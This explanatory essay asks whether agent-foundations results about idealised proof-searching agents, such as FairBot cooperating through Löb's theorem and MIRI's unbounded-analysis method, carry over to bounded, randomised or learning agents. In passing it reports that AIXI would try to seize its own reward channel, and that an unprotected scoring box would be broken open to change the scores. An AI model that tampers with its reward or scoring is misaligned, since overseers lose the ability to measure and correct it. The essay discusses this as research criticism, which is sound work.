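# Do formal-logic results about idealised agents hold for bounded, randomised and realistic agents?

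## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

Agent foundations is a theoretical field, on the border of mathematical logic, game theory and decision theory, that studies how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and choose actions. Some of its best-known results concern computer programs that choose an action by searching for proofs about another program or about themselves. Two such programs can cooperate in a game where, on the textbook analysis, both players betray each other. Valid reasoning can also lead such a program to a bad choice. The theorems describe programs with unlimited time, no randomness and exact knowledge of each other's code. No real agent is like that, and how much of the theory still holds depends a good deal on which assumption one removes.

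### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Most of this work uses one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
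|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Player 1: D** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

A player who switches from C to D gains one unit and lowers the other player's payoff by two, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

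Suppose that each player submits a program, and that each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, was thinking of software that acts for people over the Internet, and his example is two programmers deciding whether to open some private disk space to public use. He builds on John von Neumann's observation from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs, but the resulting actions need not be an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

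Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two players' source files, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to deviate. The same method works for any game with any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which plays an agreed combination of strategies when all the files match and punishes a player whose file differs. Tennenholtz uses this method to show that program equilibria can produce every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit that player to.

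Adding a comment to one of two identical copy-checking programs makes them defect against each other, even though the comment does not affect how the program runs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently arrived at the same program, McAfee in 1984 as a formula of recursion theory and Howard in 1988 in BASIC. These two versions would have defected against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile", and nobody in the literature seems to dispute this.

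Programmers could give each program a list of acceptable opponents, but then they must foresee one another, and the program itself does no reasoning. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains a simulation of the other program, and neither finishes. Using proofs can avoid this problem, because one can often prove what a program will do without running it.

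### Statements about programs, written in arithmetic

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The system used here is Peano Arithmetic (PA) or an extension of it. PA's axioms describe the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A simple program can check a proof line by line. The notation ⊢ P means that PA proves P.

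PA is only about numbers, but it can express statements about programs using a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. The method assigns a number to every formula and every text, so that a fact about texts becomes a fact about their numbers. For any computable function there is a formula relating inputs to outputs, and for each particular input PA proves that the correct output, and no other, satisfies the formula. "Program A outputs C when given the code of program B" can therefore be translated into arithmetic. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) go further and identify an agent with a formula that has one gap. The opponent's number fills the gap, and the agent cooperates if the resulting sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false.

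Checking a proof is a computation, so the same translation gives an arithmetical relation that holds between numbers m and n exactly when m encodes a proof of the sentence whose number is n. This relation defines the provability box, where □P is the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that encodes a proof of P". The sentence □ₖP adds the condition that the proof has at most k symbols.

The argument that follows depends on three facts about the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Martin Löb formulated them by simplifying an older, more complicated set.

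- (a) If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. Given an actual proof of P, PA can verify that it is one.
- (b) ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). A proof of an implication and a proof of its first half combine into a proof of its second half.
- (c) ⊢ □P → □□P. This is fact (a) again, this time as a theorem inside PA.

The list omits a fourth candidate, □P → P, or "if P has a proof, then P". Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA presumably accepts this for every P, but PA cannot prove it for every P. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* illustrates why. The sentence □P requires only that some number encode a proof. The axioms of PA do not exclude "nonstandard" numbers, which come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Such a number might encode a "proof" with infinitely many steps, which would not guarantee that P is true.

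The last tool is self-reference. By the diagonal lemma, for every formula F with one gap there is a sentence Ψ such that ⊢ Ψ ↔ F(the number of Ψ), so Ψ is in effect equivalent to a statement about itself. The programming counterpart is that one can write a program with access to its own source code.

### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem (1955), PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") exactly when it proves P.

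Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows it. It would still seem safe to say that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false. So a sound system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

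The classical proof takes only a few lines. Assume that ⊢ □P → P.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence Ψ such that ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). Read it as "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. Facts (a) and (b), applied to the left-to-right half of step 1, give ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P).
3. Fact (c) gives ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
5. The assumption turns □P into P, so ⊢ □Ψ → P.
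6. This is the right-hand side of step 1. Hence ⊢ Ψ.
7. Fact (a) now gives ⊢ □Ψ.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give ⊢ P.

The proof uses the assumption only at step 5. The other steps would hold for any sentence P. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, grant that the argument may not satisfy intuition, because it is hard to connect Ψ with anything the agents do. They pose the open problem of whether an entire proof that refers to itself can replace Ψ.

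A special case that matters below is when P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to the sentence "PA does not prove a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that sentence, it also proves the contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### FairBot against itself

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. LaVictoire's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that announced the paper by Barasz and colleagues, traces FairBot to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. We first consider the version with no limit on proof length.

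FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because that program's cooperation is trivial to prove, and defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. It is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only truths, the opponent does cooperate.

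Most people asked what happens when FairBot plays FairBot say, wrongly, that both defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question got it wrong at first, himself included. Critch and colleagues later reported that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty got it wrong after around five minutes of discussion in small groups. These are informal tallies from talks, and the question concerned a FairBot with a very large limit on proof length, but the same reasoning leads to the wrong answer without the limit.

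One might expect two FairBots to defect against each other, because each cooperates only once it has a proof that the other cooperates. A proof that FairBot 1 cooperates would apparently have to include a proof that FairBot 2 finds a proof that FairBot 1 finds a proof, and so on. No finite text could contain all that, so by this reasoning there is no proof and both programs defect. A more cautious person might say that the definition leaves the outcome open, because it is consistent with both possibilities: a proof exists and both cooperate, or no proof exists and both defect.

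Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with itself. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of FairBot, if there is a proof of P then FairBot cooperates. PA can prove this from the code, so ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The infinite tower of nested searches never arises, because the proof gets its circularity from the single sentence Ψ.

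Barasz and colleagues show that the argument does not depend on the two players being the same program. Suppose two FairBots have different code, and let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their definitions give ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half, so ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem yields ⊢ A and B. The programs may be written in different languages and may even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common for the argument to work.

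FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems have little in common. If one searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the other in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", they still cooperate, because they need only the derivation above. But the false axiom leaves the first FairBot open to exploitation. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. Assuming PA is consistent, the opponent defects, but the FairBot uses its false axiom to prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0. Safety from exploitation requires a proof system whose theorems are true.

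The logic favours cooperation, although defection looked equally consistent. LaVictoire's explanation is that both programs search for a proof of cooperation, so a proof about one leads to a proof about the other. No similar argument supports defection. FairBot defects when it finds no proof, so to prove that FairBot defects against itself, PA would have to prove that some sentence has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The outcome therefore depends on which proof a program searches for. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Exchanging C and D in the two-line argument shows that two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

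A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Suppose that one player keeps FairBot and the other submits a different program. If FairBot cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, so its owner still gets 2. If FairBot defects, the owner gets at most 1. Copy-checking achieved the same equilibrium, but it required the files to match. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3, so Barasz and colleagues designed a refinement called PrudentBot.

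### Agents that compare their own actions

FairBot cooperates on a single condition, which its programmer wrote in. A more general design picks whichever action it can prove to have the best result. Contributors to LessWrong developed it in a series of posts, several of them from 2011 and 2012, as a model of updateless decision theory, a proposal on which an agent asks what would follow if its program gave one output or another. For every action a, the agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if this program outputs a, then the payoff is u", and it then takes the action with the highest u. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, it might look for proofs of "if this program outputs C, the payoff is 2" and "if this program outputs D, the payoff is 1". The program is deterministic and will give only one of the two outputs, so at least one of these sentences concerns an action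 that it will not take. The agent still needs that sentence to compare the two actions. Yet in ordinary logic a conditional with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. If the program in fact outputs C, then "if this program outputs D, the payoff is 1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with a payoff of zero. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not in fact give, but PA has only the ordinary conditional. Using that conditional instead can lead to spurious proofs, which are valid proofs that an action leads to a bad result, where the conclusion is true only because the agent finds the proof and so does not take the action.

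### What the theorems assume

Both designs rest on four idealisations. The most conspicuous is unlimited proof search. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't indicate its length. An unlimited FairBot is also not, strictly speaking, a program, because if no proof exists, it searches forever and never gets to defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that answers correctly whether a sentence has a proof. It is still possible to compute who cooperates with whom. They wrote a program that works out the result for any two agents of a broad class that includes FairBot, by manipulating formulas with boxes in them instead of searching for proofs. They regard the unlimited power mainly as a "conceptual simplification", because logicians already have versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In 2022, Critch and colleagues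 called the approach highly promising but found it unclear whether existing results in logic suffice for limited versions of all the agents in the 2014 papers.

The agents are also deterministic. The derivation depends on "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" having a definite truth value. If a program tosses a coin before acting, the corresponding sentence is true on some runs and false on others. Tennenholtz allowed his programs to choose at random, and his result still holds because they compare texts and don't have to predict each other's actions. For agents that reason about each other, Barasz and colleagues left probability as an open problem and expected it to introduce all the complications of bargaining.

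Barasz and colleagues single out exact knowledge of the other player's source code as their most artificial assumption. They think people's ability to read one another resembles it only very slightly. Governments and corporations may come closer, they think, but they wouldn't apply the theorems straightforwardly to those either. They claim to have shown that this sort of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

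Finally, these agents reason only by proof. FairBot defects if it has no proof that its opponent will cooperate, even if it has overwhelming evidence. People and working software base nearly all their beliefs about each other on track records, resemblance and partial inspection, which are weaker than proof. The guarantee that FairBot is unexploitable also assumes that whatever PA proves is true. People studying FairBot can make that assumption, but by Löb's theorem an agent that reasons only by proofs in PA cannot establish it in general.

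## The case for studying unlimited agents first

Much of the work on agents that search for proofs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. Its researchers deliberately studied unlimited agents, knowing that no real agent has unlimited time. The article *unbounded analysis* defines the method as working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than any physical machine could supply. A solution is unbounded if it needs that much power and bounded if it can run on a real computer.

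The article distinguishes unlimited computing power from "unrealism", which covers agents that know their environment perfectly or interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. FairBot's endless search for proofs requires unlimited computing power, while its exact knowledge of the opponent's code is an example of unrealism.

### The argument from confusion

A program that solves a problem on a limited computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if nobody can write a program that would solve the problem even on an unlimited computer, more computing power would not help. People are, in the article's words, "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work". The proposal is to clear up the confusion first, in the simplest setting where it still arises, and to work on efficiency afterwards.

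As a test, Soares (2015) asks in *MIRI's Approach* how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody then knew how to do it.

We can fully specify a program for a task that looks harder, answering questions about pictures, though it would be hopelessly slow. Suppose an indestructible box shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The program could treat every program up to some level of complexity as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that conflict with what it has seen, weight the rest by simplicity and give the answer with the best predicted score. (The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break it open and change the scores.) The diamond problem has no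 box to provide a score. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares could not say how to build such a model, even by brute force.

He concludes that AI has two sorts of open problem. Some have a known solution in principle but no practical one, and he thinks deep learning is a powerful tool for these. Others have no known solution even in principle, and MIRI worked on those. He does not expect anyone to run the algorithms that result from this work. He compares it to probability theory, which engineers use to see where a practical system will work and where it will fail, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

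In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) apply the argument to choice. They want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best thing the agent can do. They argue that someone who cannot state such a procedure is probably not ready to write heuristics that approximate it. One of their candidates closely resembles the agents that compare their own actions by searching for proofs in PA. Like the unlimited FairBot, it needs an oracle. They call this "forgivable" because they intend the procedure to define the best choice, not to be run.

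The definition has a fault that the oracle's extra computing power does not fix. Suppose the outputs High, Med and Low bring payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to find the best output for a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that this program never outputs Med. It therefore also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3", since a conditional with a false first half is true. The procedure tries the highest payoff first, so if it considers Med before High, it names Med as the best output. Someone who favours studying unlimited agents first would count finding this fault as a success for the method, because in a practical program one might have blamed it on a crude approximation.

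*unbounded analysis* adds that exact specifications let people settle arguments. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that maximises a reward signal using unlimited computing power. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that it was meant to work differently, because the design was fully specified. The article also suggests that more capable agents may sometimes behave more like the ideal. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones seem to a human observer simply to play good moves. This point bears more directly than the others on whether idealised results hold for real agents, but it is a conjecture about a trend, supported by one example.

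### Poe, Shannon and chess

Chess is also the main example for the method as a whole. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that supposedly played chess. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hidden inside. He relied partly on his knowledge of stage magic, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. In a calculating engine like Charles Babbage's, each step follows necessarily from the one before. Poe wrote that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and that the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence anyway.

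In 1950 Claude Shannon published a design for a program that plays chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every legal reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. The list is finite because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards, labelling each final position a win, a draw or a loss and giving every earlier position the best label the player to move can reach. To choose a move, it looks up the labels. Each step is as determinate as a sum on Babbage's engine, and the opponent's freedom to choose doesn't change this, because the list already includes every reply.

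No computer could search the whole tree. Shannon went on to limited methods, such as looking a certain number of moves ahead and then judging the position by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov only in 1997, after several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. The article stresses the 47-year gap between Shannon's work and this win, so its case does not assume that a solution in principle is nearly a solution in practice.

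The example shows that Poe's trouble was conceptual. A larger engine would not have helped him, and Deep Blue's code would probably have helped less than Shannon's outline, because the idea of searching a tree is hard to see among so many details. But the example does not show that thinking about unlimited machines is the quickest way to such an idea. The article grants that Poe might have found it by building a device that checks whether moves are legal and then trying to make it pick one. It credits Shannon's advantage mostly to the theory of computation that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had developed since Poe's time.

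The chess example was also chosen with hindsight. Soares adds Turing and Church's theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability, but a list of successes doesn't show how often foundational work of this kind fails. The perfect program also lacks a skill that a limited player needs. A good player who sees a surprising sacrifice wonders what the opponent has noticed. A program that has searched the whole tree doesn't need to do this, so studying it would not teach anyone how.

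### Guarding against empty solutions

With infinite computing power, it is easy to write down a solution that explains nothing. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a first test would expose can survive for years. The article advises distrusting an unbounded solution that came too easily. For example, someone might define the ideal chess program as the one that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and give this quantity a Greek letter. The definition looks formal, but no programmer could use it, even on an unlimited computer, without also knowing how to calculate goodness. A solution passes the article's test if one can write out the whole program, at least in outline, without relying on an unexplained oracle for any step.

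An otherwise exact definition can also contain a vague term. AIXI's design assumes that the agent's actions cannot damage the agent. Adding a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" would not complete the design for an agent that could drop an anvil on its own head. Nobody has said how to calculate that term, and working that out is the entire problem.

One can also require an unbounded algorithm to be the limit of bounded ones, so that a large enough finite computer approximates it as closely as one likes. Proof search on its own meets this requirement, because a program can check all proofs of up to k symbols, and as k grows it finds every proof.

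When a solution for unbounded agents turns out to be uninformative, the article proposes stating exactly what is wrong with it and requiring new solutions to avoid that flaw. Its example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, this seems easy. The agent simulates exactly what the successor would think and do, works out the consequences for the world, and builds the successor if they are good. This agent never has to generalise or use probabilities, and the solution gives no hint of how a real agent could trust a successor.

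The defect is that an agent must be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly, because it must hold all of the successor's workings and still have room to run and judge them. It could approve only smaller successors, which could in turn approve only smaller ones. An agent could therefore never improve itself by this method. To do so, it must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The article calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

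This leads to a second model, in which the agent and its successor are deterministic, the environment has known rules, and the agent searches without limit for a proof that the successor's design will have good effects. The model is still wildly unrealistic, but it is worth studying because nobody knew how to build a satisfactory agent even there, as an obstacle related to Löb's theorem obstructs self-trust. According to the article, the obstacle may be an artefact of using logic and may vanish for agents that reason with probabilities, but if so, someone should show how probabilistic reasoning removes it.

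People who favour this method do not recommend it for every problem. Engineers have running code for robotic cars and understand what the code must do, so there would be little point in a paper on how to steer an idealised car with infinite computing power. The closer one thinks existing techniques are to the goal, the less reason there is to go back to foundations, and opinion on how close they are has changed since these texts appeared. A reader commenting under *unbounded analysis* points out that a claim there about what is "current" dates from a decade ago and that nobody can now make it with confidence. Soares and Fallenstein considered that practical smarter-than-human systems might arrive before the theory was ready. Researchers might then ask the system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted, but they would need to understand enough to trust it with that task.

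### From solvable problems to theorems that transfer

Replacing limited computers with unlimited ones is sound when the question is whether any program can do a given job. The theorems about FairBot instead describe what one particular program does when its proof search has no limit. With a proof budget of ten symbols, FairBot will find no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it will defect even against itself. A claim that is true of FairBot with unlimited search can therefore be false once the search is limited. When two FairBots with budgets play each other, changing the budget changes both the search and the program that the search is about. So the theorems don't carry over to bounded FairBots merely because unlimited proof search is the mathematical limit of bounded searches.

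Jacob Cannell, commenting on *MIRI's Approach*, suggested that assuming lots of computing power might make a problem harder. Soares answered that "you can always just… not use it". Kaj Sotala replied that the assumption could still lead researchers to focus on the wrong part of the problem. An agent like AIXI can replace all its rough models of the world with one exact model, which raises the question of what happens to its goal about diamonds if the exact model contains no carbon atoms. A limited agent always has several models for different purposes rather than a single true one, and the task is to keep "carbon" meaning the same thing across them. Sotala thought this was a better question and that ordinary experimental work was well suited to answering it.

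Soares's answer is weaker still for games, as an example that he and Fallenstein take from Slepnev shows. A person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person has heard this and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9, so it does best by writing 1. The agent loses out because it can predict so well, and leaving the ability unused would help only if the person knew in advance that it would be unused. So a game between two unlimited players is not just an easier version of the game between two limited ones. AIXI's specification avoids this difficulty by giving unlimited computing power to the agent but not to the environment. That approach doesn't work for two FairBots, because each is part of the other's environment.

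The best reply is that supporters of the method never promised that every theorem would transfer to real agents. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers, and one doubted that these logical problems would affect agents that rely on heuristics. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if the heuristics approximate something that does not work, they probably won't work well either. He said that MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that he did not expect advanced AI to consist of theorem provers. But he largely agreed with another reviewer that good probabilistic reasoners would probably not face the logical obstacle to self-trust, since people more or less manage to trust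 themselves. If so, a method can fail in its exact form while a looser version works. The failures of idealised agents are therefore a good guide to where real agents might have problems, but weak evidence that they will.

MIRI makes the positive case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of gravity. Its mathematicians study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. They know nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, but they argue that anyone who can't solve this problem can't plot a course to the Moon either, since air and weather only make things harder. If they could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, they might add steering jets and have some chance of getting there in reality. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics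 would be useful for such a trip, but notes that many other problems were at least as difficult.

Some results about idealised agents still roughly hold when their assumptions are slightly wrong, just as a small disturbance pushes a rocket only slightly off course and steering jets can correct it. Soares and Fallenstein answer the objection that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves by saying that it still seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match one's action 90% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then brings 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. (This calculation assumes that the chance of a match is the same whichever action one takes, and causal decision theorists reject that way of reasoning.) Cooperation by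 proof does not tolerate small deviations in this way, because if the shortest proof is one symbol over budget, FairBot does not find it and defects.

### Critch's conjecture

A bolder reply is that Löb's theorem is an instance of something more general than logic. Critch says in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that acquaintances had told him agents with limited proof search would cooperate just as unlimited ones do. He had seen no satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, because claims that nobody has written up are sometimes false. He then proved a version for limited proofs himself. After studying the argument closely enough to generalise it, he came to suspect "a more robust fixed-point-finding phenomenon" that could appear in many other media, even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning.

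A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. The sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is a fixed point up to logical equivalence, because substituting Ψ for "this sentence" in the template "if this sentence is provable, then P" gives a sentence equivalent to Ψ. Critch thinks other systems that can reason about their own conclusions might also settle on fixed points, and so show the same odd behaviour, including cooperation between programs that each cooperate only once assured that the other will.

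This is a conjecture. Critch says that the claim is much harder to formalise than his theorem, and he gives no experimental evidence for it. Stating it precisely would require defining what it means for a neural network to have concluded something, and then finding counterparts to the three facts about the provability box. Those facts hold without exception for PA, but would hold only roughly for a network that usually, but not always, recognises its own conclusions. Nobody has shown how much error is possible before the argument no longer implies cooperation.

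## The case for starting from limits, learning and noise

Before Critch proved his theorem about limited proofs, he doubted that such a theorem existed. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he says his biggest complaint about the 2014 paper on FairBot was that its agents are "not actually algorithms", since the paper defines them by a condition they must satisfy and gives no procedure.

He wondered whether their odd behaviour came from their unlimited computing power. An infinite object can contain a complete copy of itself. For example, a fractal drawn with infinite precision contains exact smaller copies of itself, but no picture made of finitely many pixels does. Perhaps only an infinite reasoner can model itself fully enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

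The short argument that FairBot cooperates with its copy no longer works once the program has a proof limit. Suppose FairBot searches only for proofs of up to k = 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and let P be "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". To apply Löb's theorem, PA must prove □P → P, where □P means that P has a proof of any length. The code guarantees only □ₖP → P, where the proof must fit within the limit. If every proof of P is longer than that, the program never finds one, and the code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Löb's theorem therefore can't be applied as it was in the unlimited case, though this doesn't show that the two programs defect.

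Critch had the same doubt about a less attractive agent. IndignationBot defects if it finds a proof of the sentence Q, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. It defects even against a program that always cooperates, although a proof of Q seems impossible in that case. If IndignationBot finds a proof of Q, it defects, which makes the first half of Q false and therefore makes Q true. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so ⊢ □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ Q. IndignationBot finds the proof and defects. The proof is spurious, so if a limit on proof length did block arguments of this kind, it would remove some of the theory's embarrassing results as well as its successes.

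### What a theory of learning agents should guarantee

Critch's remedy was to put the limit into the definition of the agent and then check which theorems still held. Vanessa Kosoy wants a different kind of theorem. She is a critic close to the field, introduced in Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* as an independent researcher whom MIRI supports. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which updates a programme she first described in 2018, starts from AIXI, an unlimited reward-maximiser that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours the simpler ones. Kosoy regards AIXI as a useful toy model and builds her programme around its faults.

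One fault is that no computer can run it. Restricting it to hypotheses that take limited computing power makes it computable, but usually still too slow to be practical. Fast learning algorithms exist for environments with few possible states, but such environments are too simple to describe much of the real world.

Another fault concerns what it means for AIXI to be optimal. It does best on average over all the environments it thinks possible, but any agent lives in only one of them. Kosoy asks for a guarantee that holds in each environment separately. Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent should end up doing nearly as well as if it had known this from the start. Learning theorists call the shortfall regret:

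regret of an agent in environment e = (highest expected payoff that any policy achieves in e) − (the agent's own expected payoff in e)

A set of environments is learnable if a single learning method has regret that tends to zero in every one of them as the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future. On this account, an agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact. Kosoy thinks human intelligence hints at a guarantee of this sort, because evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets.

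Such guarantees are hard to get. Suppose that one of two buttons leads to a payoff of 1 for ever, the other leads to 0 for ever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that presses button A with probability p has regret 1 − p if A is the good button and p if B is, so any agent has regret of at least ½ in one of the two cases. Kosoy calls such irreversible moves traps, and the real world has many of them. Removing the traps is not enough to make guarantees easy to get. If a reward appears only after the agent types in a password of n binary digits, the agent needs around 2ⁿ attempts, even though it can always start again and has only n digits to learn.

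Other agents cause further difficulty. An agent with limited computing power can usually consider only hypotheses it is able to simulate. It cannot simulate an environment that contains its equal, because two agents that simulate each other never finish. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in which the agents consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. However, many such oracles are possible and all the agents must use the same one, so in effect somebody has to design the agents together.

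Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to leave part of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across all the environments that fit the hypothesis. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this leads to the usual equilibria, but in 2018 Kosoy did not know what it would lead to in other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy has since analysed regret for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard problem in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, but that setting is still very different from one in which two programs read each other's code.

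By these standards, FairBot is an odd place to start. It is one particular algorithm, whereas Kosoy wants to decide first what an agent should guarantee, then use algorithms mainly to show that the guarantee can be met. FairBot also receives its opponent's code at the start, so it has nothing to learn.

Kosoy makes a similar complaint about decision theory, where the agent in the usual puzzles starts with a complete model of its situation. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes looks better because the predictor has already acted. But if AIXI faced the problem many times, it would learn to take only the closed box, because the large sum is there when it does. Kosoy's working hypothesis in 2018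 was that progress on learning would solve or dissolve most of decision theory.

One objection is that some important choices come only once. In the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a critic pointed out that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it rather than by trial and error. Kosoy answered that she uses "learning" for any way of doing well in an initially unknown environment, including using earlier knowledge to rule out an action without trying it. This is a fair answer, but the guarantee then depends on there being enough warning of traps in the environment, and she had no settled way of stating that assumption. Two FairBots, by contrast, cooperate the first time they meet, with no history to learn from.

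Kosoy also leaves some realistic limits for later. In 2018 she proposed first working out how much data an agent needs, then requiring a running time that is manageable when there are few hypotheses, and only then requiring fully practical running times. Her disagreement with MIRI about computation is therefore partly one of degree, while their disagreement about learning is more fundamental.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

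Someone might accept all of Kosoy's complaints about FairBot and still doubt that her own theory will describe anything real. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the best-known version of this doubt. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness".

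Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Physicists can write down an equation for momentum and prove things about it. Fitness is just as useful to biologists, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Brains and neural networks are messy, and most human reasoning consists of drawing loose connections between vague concepts, which nobody knows how to formalise.

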